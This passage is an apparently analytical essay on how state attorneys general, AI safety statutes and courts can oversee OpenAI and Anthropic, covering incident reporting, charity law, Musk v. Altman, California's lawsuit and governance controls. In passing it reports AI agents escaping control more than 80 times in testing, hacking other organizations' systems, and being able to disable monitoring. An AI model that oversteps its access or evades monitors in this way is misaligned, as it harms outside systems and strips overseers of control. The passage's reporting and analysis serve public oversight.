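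Oddly, the two attorneys general who agreed to let OpenAI restructure may learn of the incident later than Illinois's attorney general, who has no special relationship with the company. Illinois's attorney general hears within three days, but the other two may have to wait for a quarterly meeting. If the last meeting was in mid-February, the next would be in mid-May, and OpenAI might not put the incident on the agenda.

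California's emergency office could pass the report to the attorney general sooner, since SB 53 allows it to share reports with appropriate state agencies, but it does not have to. None of the three laws provides for sending a report to Delaware.

The report should not take long to write. California asks for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. OpenAI could send one document to every office on Thursday and copy the SSC.

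A disagreement over whether an incident must be reported would do more damage than a late report. OpenAI's lawyers might conclude that probing a network without damaging it did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. On that reading, California's law would require no incident report. Unless someone inside the company complained, the emergency office would not know about the decision and would have little reason to question it.

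Outsiders would struggle to check any of this because California exempts the reports from its public records law, and Illinois amended its own to keep some of the information confidential. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly totals without naming companies, which will at least show whether developers report anything.

### How charity supervision differs from AI regulation

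An attorney general who supervises a charity asks whether its directors are using its assets and powers for its purpose. This question is broad, and the state can ask it before anyone is injured. Jennings could ask the Foundation why it has no staff to oversee safety, or why its directors approved a release despite a warning. But the standard is vague, and in practice OpenAI controls most of the evidence.

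An AI regulator asks narrower questions, such as whether a defined incident happened, whether the developer reported it on time, and whether it followed its own framework. These questions are easier to answer, and violations carry fixed penalties. But a developer can satisfy the regulator while its directors neglect the mission, because SB 53 does not specify how much risk a company should accept.

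The two systems can also treat the same change very differently. If the Foundation cut the SSC's powers in half, California's attorney general would be entitled to advance notice. SB 53 would apply only if OpenAI's published framework described those powers, and OpenAI would then have to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

California's attorney general supervises OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and enforces SB 53. He can therefore compare what the company reports to the California Office of Emergency Services with what the Foundation tells him. Delaware's attorney general can also supervise the Foundation, but Delaware receives no reports under these three laws.

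### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic has never been a charity, so it has no agreement like OpenAI's with a state attorney general. It does not have to meet with a charity regulator every quarter or give one 21 days' notice before changing the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reports it must make on its public benefit go to its stockholders.

Anthropic's safety duties to state officials come mainly from the AI laws. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI as developers the Illinois law is meant to cover. Anthropic must report critical safety incidents to California now, and to New York and Illinois from January 2027. It must also summarize its assessments of internal risk and, from 2028, pay for an annual audit. In the March example, Anthropic would face the same deadlines as OpenAI.

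The difference matters when an incident falls below the statutory threshold. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Not For Private Gain attributes those breaches to a misconfigured test environment, so they may well not count as deception under SB 53, and there is no public sign that anyone was injured. If OpenAI had a similar incident, an attorney general could raise it at the next quarterly meeting as a question about the mission, but no official has a regular meeting at which to ask Anthropic about one.

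Anthropic told the public anyway, which is some evidence that it discloses more than the law requires. A company under more financial pressure might choose differently. The trustees would then be best placed to object, but none of the state reports has to go to them.

### Whether directors are personally responsible

SB 53 places its reporting duties and penalties, including fines for missed deadlines, on the developer. No director has to sign an incident report or certify its accuracy. New York and Illinois also place incident-reporting duties on developers. Federal law is stricter on financial reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify its accounts.

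The California agreement doesn't make directors personally responsible either. In paragraph 18, the nonprofit Foundation promises that members of a board committee will be available to meet with the state, but the parties to the agreement are the attorney general and the Foundation, and a company lawyer signed for the Foundation. If a committee member refused to meet, the Foundation would be in breach, rather than the member.

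Directors could still be liable to the company for breaching their duty to monitor. The new statutes strengthen such a claim by making some safety failures legal violations, but the claim would probably still fail if managers had withheld the relevant information from the directors.

SB 53 makes it harder for a board to remain unaware of safety risks, or for a director to claim that nobody told the board. A large developer must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and must send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. At least once a quarter, it must share the complaints and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in the complaint.

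At OpenAI, this rule may not cover the two directors who most need the information, Kolter and Paul Christiano. It applies to directors of the developer, which is presumably the for-profit company or one of its subsidiaries, and both men sit only on the Foundation's board. Kolter can claim the complaints through his right to the board's safety information, but Christiano would have to rely on Kolter or the company to pass them on.

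## What attorneys general and courts can enforce

The law limits who can sue a board, and the limits differ for charities and companies with stockholders. For example, if Zico Kolter concluded that the OpenAI Foundation's other directors were ignoring its mission, he could vote against them, warn the state, and perhaps sue them, while an OpenAI user who reached the same conclusion could do little except complain.

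### Who can sue over a charity

The attorney general is the usual plaintiff when a charity's directors breach their duties. Courts don't let most other people sue, partly because a charity with many beneficiaries could otherwise face repeated lawsuits and have to spend charitable money defending them.

Directors can sometimes sue their fellow directors as well. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees challenge the majority's plan to change what the college taught. The court reasoned that an attorney general may not hear about misconduct, or may be too busy to act on it, while the trustees know what is going on. By that reasoning, Kolter or Paul Christiano could sue without persuading any of the nine dual directors. But Delaware law governs most disputes about the Foundation's internal affairs,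 and a Delaware judge would not have to follow *Holt*.

Courts also make a narrow exception for people with a special interest, such as the few residents of a charitable home that is about to close, but almost nobody could claim such an interest in a mission to benefit all of humanity.

Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't control a nonprofit's choice to convert. But a donor may have a claim if specific terms of the gift created a charitable trust, meaning a legal duty to use the money for a particular purpose. Elon Musk's lawsuit depended on this exception.

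The Foundation is in a much better position to sue OpenAI Group PBC than any donor is. It is a large stockholder and a party to the contract that gives its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an approval right. But the directors who sit on both boards would decide whether to sue a company they help run.

### Who can sue over a public benefit corporation

Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty at a PBC. Under section 367 of the Delaware statute, they must together own at least 2% of the shares when they sue or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*).

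The table applies these thresholds using a value of $2 trillion for Anthropic, roughly its value when trading opened in November 2026, and $852 billion for OpenAI, the valuation given in Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

| Company | 2% of its shares | Smallest holding that can sue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, listed | $40 billion | $2 million |
| Anthropic, if it were still private at the same value | $40 billion | $40 billion |
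| OpenAI Group PBC, private | About $17 billion | About $17 billion |

At the opening price of $111.50, $2 million buys about 18,000 Anthropic shares, or one millionth of the company. Twenty investors with $100,000 each could combine their holdings and sue. If Anthropic were still private at the same value, even a co-founder with an average stake of about $27 billion would not meet the 2% rule. The listing therefore allowed thousands of people to sue whom that rule would have excluded.

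An advocacy group could buy enough shares to qualify, but if it first bought stock after a reckless release, it generally couldn't bring this kind of suit over that release. Section 367 leaves in place the other conditions for derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. One of them, in section 327, generally requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision. A group that bought in time would still have to overcome the protection that the PBC statute gives to informed and disinterested directors, and any money it recovered would go to Anthropic.

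Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably can't use this route, because its single share falls far short of both thresholds. The trustees can replace directors who neglect the public benefit, but they can't bring a balancing claim against those directors unless another document gives the trustees a right to sue.

It is unclear whether section 367 would apply to a suit over OpenAI's mission-only rule. The section covers actions to enforce the statutory balancing requirement, and the mission-only rule is a separate charter clause. A small stockholder could therefore argue that they can sue to enforce the clause without meeting the section's minimum holding. OpenAI would probably respond that such a suit is in substance an action to enforce the balancing requirement.

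### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in California, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business for private gain. Microsoft was also a defendant.

Musk's first attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring failed in March 2025. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found emails among the founders "highly suggestive", but she refused an injunction because whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also indicated that the balance of fairness would favor Musk if there was a trust.

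OpenAI (2025) then asked the judge to reject the trust claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing to bring it and that there was no trust for him to enforce. In January 2026 she ruled that donating through an intermediary did not take away Musk's standing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she called the evidence unclear but noted Musk's claim that he had attached terms to his gifts requiring OpenAI to be open source and remain a nonprofit.

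Four claims against OpenAI survived that ruling: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. The judge narrowed the claims against Microsoft, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). The fraud claims seem to have dropped out before the verdict, since accounts of the verdict describe only three counts.

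The trial lasted three weeks and produced the testimony about the SSC and the evidence of directors' outside investments. Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so the final decision was the judge's. She immediately adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

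A plaintiff has three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates of August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 for Musk's three counts. The jury found that any harm to him occurred before those dates. Musk had testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early work should have known much sooner.

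Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. An appeal from his company xAI reached that court over the summer, in a separate case about trade secrets.

The case settled very little about OpenAI's charitable purpose, because the jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether the restructuring breached it. The January ruling suggests that a donor with evidence of specific terms can get to trial, but it is one trial judge's view of one donor's evidence. Even if Musk had won, the result might have done little for safety, because the two terms he claimed concerned open-source technology and nonprofit status.

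The verdict shows how easily a private plaintiff can run out of time, but section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to bring many claims over charitable property. If a breach occurred in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm, a private claim with a three-year limit would have expired in 2022, while the state could sue until 2029.

Musk could not make California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, help him pursue his lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta asked the court to remove him from the case, citing the state's constitutional immunity from suits in federal court, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Other critics can only ask Bonta to act. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has asked him to commission an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets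 and to check whether OpenAI is keeping the promises it made to the state in 2025.

### The California agreement as an enforcement document

Those promises are in the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with the Foundation. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes over it, and both sides have accepted the court's authority. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum contains all the agreed terms, so OpenAI doesn't have to honor assurances from the negotiations that aren't in the text.

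The agreement sets no penalties for a breach and gives outsiders no right to enforce it. Not For Private Gain can call OpenAI "potentially noncompliant", but only the state can ask the judge in San Francisco to act on that claim.

OpenAI might argue that some paragraphs aren't promises, because the document calls its 21 main paragraphs "Representations", a word lawyers often use for statements of fact. The state could reply that the words "It is therefore agreed" introduce them and that most describe what OpenAI "will" do. The state's reading is better, because a statement of fact could hardly require annual reports for years to come.

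The state's decision not to object to the restructuring also depends on the representations, because paragraph 22 makes it conditional on OpenAI having left out no facts material to the review. If documents from the Musk trial showed that OpenAI had hidden an important conflict of interest from Bonta's staff in 2025, the state could argue that it never gave a valid non-objection and could challenge the restructuring itself. Paragraph 28 would help the state do so because it preserves all of the attorney general's other rights. Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI withheld such a fact.

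### What a court could order

No court has interpreted the agreement, so the table reflects a judgment about what the state could reasonably request under that agreement and general charity law.

| Failure | What the state could request | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Foundation won't meet officials or provide the SSC's contract | An order to do so | Some duties are vague, such as being "available to meet" |
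| The Foundation is about to approve a change of control without notice | An order stopping the approval | The state has to find out before the deal closes |
| OpenAI gave the state false information in 2025 | A ruling that the non-objection is void, then changes to the restructuring | Investors and employees have relied on the deal |
| Directors knowingly ignore the mission on a safety decision | Their removal, and repayment of any loss to the charity | Proving what the directors knew and considered |

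An order to comply is the most realistic remedy in the first two cases. A first breach carries no penalty, but disobeying a judge's order is contempt of court and can lead to fines. Damages would rarely help, because the state loses no money when the Foundation skips a meeting.

The order would bind the Foundation most clearly, since it is the party to the agreement. If the company refused to cooperate, the Foundation would have to use its own powers, including the power to replace the company's directors.

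A court would be very reluctant to reverse the whole restructuring. OpenAI has raised money and issued stock under the new structure, and many people who would lose from a reversal did nothing wrong. A judge who found a serious breach would more likely change how OpenAI makes decisions, for example by ordering the Foundation to appoint more nonprofit-only directors.

### The force of Delaware's statement

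Delaware's document looks weaker as a contract than California's. The Delaware Department of Justice calls it a "Statement of No Objection", meaning that the attorney general will not oppose the deal, and describes OpenAI's commitments as a condition of issuing it. If OpenAI broke a commitment, Attorney General Kathy Jennings' clearest response would be to withdraw the statement and use the powers she had before. She could also argue that OpenAI is bound by its commitments because it gave them in exchange for her decision. California doesn't need that argument, because it has a signed agreement and a court that both sides accepted.

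But Delaware has stronger powers outside the statement. The state's Court of Chancery can decide what the charters of the Foundation and the company mean, and whether their directors have met their duty of loyalty. Several of OpenAI's main commitments, including the mission-only rule, are in the company's charter, so they don't depend on the statement. Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law also lets the attorney general ask the court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. That remedy would be far too destructive for most safety failures, but it gives Jennings leverage in negotiations.

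Before the restructuring, the two attorneys general told OpenAI's board in a joint letter that its charitable mission required the safe deployment of AI. According to MLex, they added that this would be "required and enforced by our respective offices". They were clearly claiming that charity law covers safety. But California's first lawsuit over a safety incident at OpenAI relied on other laws.

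### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

In September 2026 Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that it looked forward to providing the information.

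California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and kept testing dangerous models despite signs that it couldn't contain them. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

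OpenAI disputes the allegations. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had worked constructively with Bonta's office, and was being singled out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when International Business Times UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

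The state makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, which is roughly conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires the state to prove that a director breached a duty to the charity, which probably explains much of their appeal. The state can point to the agents' behavior and OpenAI's public assurances without having to find out what the board discussed.

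The state is asking for court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, the return of any money OpenAI gained unfairly, and its profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends far more on how the court counts violations than on the number of incidents. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted each customer misled by a false statement, and there were a million, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

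The court orders would probably matter most for safety. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The SSC could arguably require the same measures without a lawsuit, under its power to order mitigations. If a judge has to impose them, that will suggest the committee either asked for too little or did not get what it asked for.

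Naming the Foundation as a defendant is awkward for the state, because any penalty the Foundation pays comes out of charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect. But doing so also treats the Foundation as responsible for the company it controls, rather than as a grantmaker that owns stock in it.

The allegation about the subpoenas is also relevant to OpenAI's duty under the 2025 agreement to inform the attorney general before their regular meetings. If OpenAI is withholding details from a formal investigation, officials are probably not getting them at those meetings either. The state could bring a separate claim under the agreement, and the same San Francisco court would hear it.

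Anthropic could face a similar suit, because the laws on nuisance and unfair competition apply to any business. In September Bonta said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

Delaware is not publicly known to have taken comparable action. In October 2025 Jennings said that she and Bonta had an "ongoing duty" to hold OpenAI accountable, especially on safety. She may be questioning the company privately, or she may prefer to let California go first. Other states with no special authority over the charity have acted more publicly. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that a coalition of 15 states, led by Iowa's attorney general, is seeking information about the attack. The coalition told Altman that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection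 and data-privacy laws, according to City & State PA (2026).

### Whether the states are able to enforce

Skeptics doubt that state officials have the political freedom, staff or technical knowledge to supervise a company like OpenAI. The political doubt is understandable because California and Delaware both have money at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Delaware depends heavily on fees from the corporations registered there, which can move their registration to another state.

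In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta's lawsuit relies on older laws that cover every kind of business, which probably makes it harder to challenge as AI regulation.

Bonta sued anyway, which is strong evidence that California is politically free to act after a public embarrassment. The Iowa-led coalition includes Texas, Utah and Alabama, so the demand for answers comes from both parties. A quiet failure, such as a safety committee that never objects to anything, would give an elected official much less reason to confront a major employer.

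Limited staff is less of an obstacle to enforcement than it sounds. California investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half and, with Delaware, got OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, accept the mission-only rule and preserve the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. California's complaint over Hugging Face lists eight lawyers besides Attorney General Bonta, which is a serious commitment to one case, though a small team compared with what OpenAI can afford.

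However, the 2025 negotiations are an imperfect guide to enforcement. OpenAI wanted to complete its restructuring, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed it, so the officials could get concessions without proving anything to a judge. Now that the restructuring is finished, OpenAI has less reason to make concessions. A state that wants a change has to persuade the company, win in court, or wait until OpenAI needs something from the state again.

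The state's most serious weakness is technical knowledge. Much of its evidence came from OpenAI, including the company's report of more than 80 losses of control. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could disable its monitoring. These facts may be enough for a case about an attack that has already happened.

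A case brought before any harm would be much harder. Suppose Bonta believed in August 2026 that the SSC should not let OpenAI release GPT-6 Astra. Within a few weeks, he would have needed access to the model, experts who could test it, and evidence strong enough to outweigh the opinion of OpenAI's staff. The state would also have had to pay for the experts.

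## Preserving the controls through restructuring and a stock-market listing

OpenAI made its largest concessions to the states when it needed them not to oppose its restructuring. A change of structure is also the easiest time for a company to drop a safeguard. If directors can repeal a safeguard at their next meeting, it will restrain them only while they agree with it. Requiring someone else's consent for the repeal may keep the safeguard in place even when directors disagree with it.

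### How xAI gave up its public benefit status

Elon Musk set up his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. xAI had ended this status by May 9, 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported on in August 2025. The company didn't announce the change, so the public didn't learn of it for about 15 months. CNBC also found that one of Musk's lawyers still described xAI as a benefit corporation in court papers after the change.

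Nevada law generally requires two-thirds of each class of stock to approve such a change, and the company must file an amendment with the state. That threshold does little if the people who want the change already hold the votes. No regulator or charity had to approve xAI's change, and its stockholders' votes have not become public.

The loss to safety was probably small, since only stockholders could have enforced the benefit duty. The secrecy is more worrying because customers, employees and officials may have relied on a commitment that no longer existed.

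Delaware's default rule is easier to satisfy than Nevada's. It requires the board to propose a charter amendment and holders of a majority of the voting stock to approve it. A PBC that wants more protection has to write it into its documents.

### Who can change each control

The table applies Delaware's default of a simple majority where the known terms do not set a different vote.

| Control | Who can change it | Vote | Notice |
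| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's mission-only rule | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | Majorities of the company's board, its voting stock and the Foundation's board | None clearly required |
| The Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI's directors | The Foundation, by approving an amendment or giving up its Class N stock | Majority of the Foundation's board; an amendment also needs the company's vote | 21 days to the states for an amendment |
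| Authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The Foundation's board | Majority | Advance notice to California, with no minimum period |
| The contract giving the SSC its approval right | The Foundation and the company | Agreement of both | Copy to California promptly afterward |
| The California agreement | The Foundation and the attorney general | Agreement of both to end it | None to the public |
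| Anthropic's public benefit purpose | The board and the stockholders | Majority of each; the founders' Class F share can supply the second | Public notice to stockholders, but none to a charity regulator |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over directors | Stockholders, in some cases with the trust's consent | A supermajority; 85% under an earlier charter | None to a charity regulator |
| The founders' 50.1% vote | Ends automatically if too few founders remain | None | 90 days, then a further 450 days |
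| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | The board | Majority | None to a charity regulator |

At OpenAI, most of these changes need the approval of two bodies, but directors who sit on both are a majority of each, so the same people could approve a change for the company and then for the charity. The notice to the attorneys general matters more than the second vote because it brings in officials who don't work with the directors.

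Anthropic divides power among people with more varied interests, but it doesn't have to notify any official before a change. The founders could provide the stockholder vote needed to drop Anthropic's public-benefit purpose, but under the default rule a majority of the board would first have to propose the amendment, and the trust can elect directors who would refuse.

Many safeguards are outside the charter, which makes them easier to change. Anthropic's pledge to pause development, for example, was part of its scaling policy, so dropping it required no charter amendment.

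### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's December 2024 proposal would have removed the most important safeguard in its structure, the nonprofit's control over how OpenAI built AI. The for-profit arm would have become a PBC and run the business. The nonprofit would have received shares in the PBC, which would have made it very rich, and used the money for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

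OpenAI justified the restructuring by saying that it needed far more capital to compete than it had once imagined, and that investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares in a simpler company. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

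The plan's critics believed that control of OpenAI was the charity's most valuable asset and that no payment could replace it. Not For Private Gain made this argument in an April 2025 open letter to the two attorneys general. The letter's signatories included former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. If the charity's purpose is to make AGI benefit humanity, a larger budget for hospitals and schools doesn't compensate for losing the power to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI's best reply was that control of a company that had run out of money would be useless to the nonprofit.

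The attorneys general had to decide only whether a charity could give up its control and still serve its purpose, not which structure would produce the best AI company. Either state could have sued to block the plan.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Bret Taylor, its chair, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. Musk's lawsuit was also moving toward trial, but the states were probably the most important source of pressure, because their authority over the charity did not depend on proving that a donor had attached conditions to a gift.

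The announcement left open what "control" would mean. The two sides negotiated its meaning over the next five months. The table compares the old structure with the result.

| Subject | Before | After October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | The nonprofit governed the for-profit arm | The Foundation appoints the company's directors |
| Priority of the mission | Over profit on every subject | Sole consideration on safety and security; balanced with other interests elsewhere |
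| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the shares, plus a warrant |
| Deciding when OpenAI has reached AGI | The nonprofit's board | An independent panel had to verify OpenAI's declaration, under its October 2025 deal with Microsoft |

The profit cap is the clearest thing OpenAI gave up. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. If a $10 million investment eventually returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. Without the cap, the investor would keep all $3 billion.

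Sam Altman argued in May 2025 that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition makes returns above the cap less likely, but the cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, when it would have the most power and its investors the most to gain from taking risks. The Foundation's shares and warrant give it part of that gain, but they don't reduce investors' incentive to take those risks.

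The cap would also be very hard to restore. Investors have since bought shares expecting unlimited returns, and they would have to agree to give that up or receive compensation. An attorney general could not realistically ask for this, but could ask for another nonprofit-only director next year with little disruption to anyone.

OpenAI has since raised more money with the nonprofit still in control. That weakens its earlier claim that investors needed the nonprofit to give up control, although the investors did get the uncapped shares they wanted.

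### What the company needs the Foundation's approval to do

The California agreement protects the compromise mainly through paragraph 7. Among other things, it requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before it:

- amends Article III of its certificate of incorporation, which states the mission
- issues more Class N stock
- creates most other kinds of stock that vote on directors
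- amends its certificate or bylaws in a way that specifically harms the Class N holder.

The agreement's notice rules also imply that the Foundation must consent to a change of control or to moving a headquarters out of California.

These rights prevent investors from taking control through a new class of shares or a cleverly worded amendment. They protect the Foundation's control much better than they protect safety. The company could cut its safety budget by half without triggering any of these rights, and the Foundation would then have to rely on the SSC or its own power to replace directors.

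The Foundation can also give up its Class N stock. Suppose investors offered $50 billion for it, and the Foundation's directors decided that the money would do more for humanity than the right to appoint a board. Under the default rules, six of the 11 directors could approve the deal. They would have a duty to the mission, but they could defend the sale with much the same argument that OpenAI made in 2024.

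California should get 21 days' advance notice of such a deal, because giving up the stock would very probably count as a change of control, even though it doesn't amend the charter. The attorney general could then sue if the sale went against the charity's purpose. A stronger agreement would have required the Foundation to get the state's consent before giving up the stock, so that the directors had to persuade the state rather than wait for it to object.

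### How Anthropic's trust can be changed or ended

Anthropic deliberately gave stockholders a way to overrule the trust. The trust's designers explained in 2023, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it as a failsafe against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as people gained experience with the trust and as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The failsafe protects investors against trustees who behave foolishly or abuse their position, but it also lets a large enough group of investors remove trustees' powers because the trustees are doing their job.

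The critical post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* highlights another provision in the designers' account. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Such a group could therefore challenge the trustees in court even without the votes to amend the trust.

The size of the supermajority has changed as Anthropic has revised its documents. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its facts, gives a threshold of 85% of voting power under an earlier charter, starting one year after the final increase in the trust's power over the board. Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) found no clause in the new version that would let other stockholders override the trust. The new version allowed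 Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes of stock.

As loops points out, the override could still be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. loops also expected Anthropic to amend its charter once more just before the listing. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a weak source that reads like a machine translation, reports that the Class T arrangement in the final prospectus has its own conditions for amendment.

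### Class E stock and the employees' vote

The listing brought in a new group of voters, employees other than the co-founders. Anthropic said on the cover of its prospectus that it would authorize Class E stock and issue it to them. The stock has no economic rights, and its holders can vote "only on certain limited matters", which the cover does not list.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. He lists this as one of ten main takeaways and does not state the required vote in that list. If he is right, Class E presumably votes on changes to the trust.

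One way to test his claim is to suppose that the old 85% threshold still applied and counted the founders' Class F share together with all the Class A shares.

| Step in the calculation | Share of the total vote |
| --- | --- |
| Votes needed to change the trust | 85% |
| Votes from the founders' Class F share | 50.1% |
| Votes still needed from Class A stockholders | 34.9% |
| All Class A votes | 49.9% |

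The founders would need 34.9 of the 49.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. They hold 1.7 billion Class A shares themselves. The Tech Portal values Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion at the $83 offer price, based on the shares outstanding, which implies roughly 13 billion shares. Amazon and Google each hold more than a billion of these, mostly without voting rights. The founders therefore have perhaps 15% of the Class A votes and would need another 55% from employees and outside investors.

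Employees alone probably don't hold that much. So if founders and employees can overrule the trust without outside help, the new rule must differ from the old one. It might, for example, require separate majorities of Class F and Class E. Four of the seven founders and just over half of the employees' votes would then be enough, and public stockholders would have no vote on the matter.

Giving employees a vote on changes to the trust could help or harm safety. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and requiring their consent would be better than letting the founders change the trust alone. But OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly backed Sam Altman against the board in 2023. If Anthropic's trustees caused the dismissal of a popular chief executive, employees could revolt in the same way and lawfully vote to remove the trustees' powers. The trustees might also avoid using those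 powers for fear of such a vote.

A trust can lose influence without any amendment. In early October, loops counted one vacancy among the four seats that the trust fills. That left three trust-elected directors and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. Until the trust filled the seat, its directors could not stop a model over his objection unless another director joined them. The trustees could fix this by electing someone, and the listing may have changed the tie-breaking rule, but the vacancy is a good reason to count the directors in office as well as the seats.

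### What happens when the founders leave

The listing introduced extra votes for the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the founders' supervoting stock was meant to help shield them from outside stockholders. The stock's voting weight adjusts if Anthropic issues more shares, so the founders keep 50.1% of the vote.

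A founder can lose membership in Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to The Straits Times. The share starts to expire when two or fewer founders "or their successors" remain. Depending on who qualifies as a successor, the share could therefore remain in force after most of the seven original founders are gone.

According to Libnanews, if the group has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The founders therefore don't lose their extra votes on day 90. If the group fell from three eligible founders to two on January 1, 2030, and nobody replaced the one who left, the first period would end on April 1, 2030, and the second on June 25, 2031. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end the arrangement.

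The trust would then have more influence than it does now. It would still elect a majority of the board. Ordinary stockholders would elect the other directors but could not replace them all at once, because the directors' terms would be staggered by then. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point.

If the trust had also lost its power, Class A stockholders would choose the whole board. On a board of seven divided into groups of two, two and three, investors who opposed the mission would need two annual elections to win a majority. The delay would give customers, employees and officials at least a year's warning, but it would not stop investors who were willing to wait.

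### What public stockholders change

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Public investors have little voting power, but they can sell their shares when they dislike a decision.

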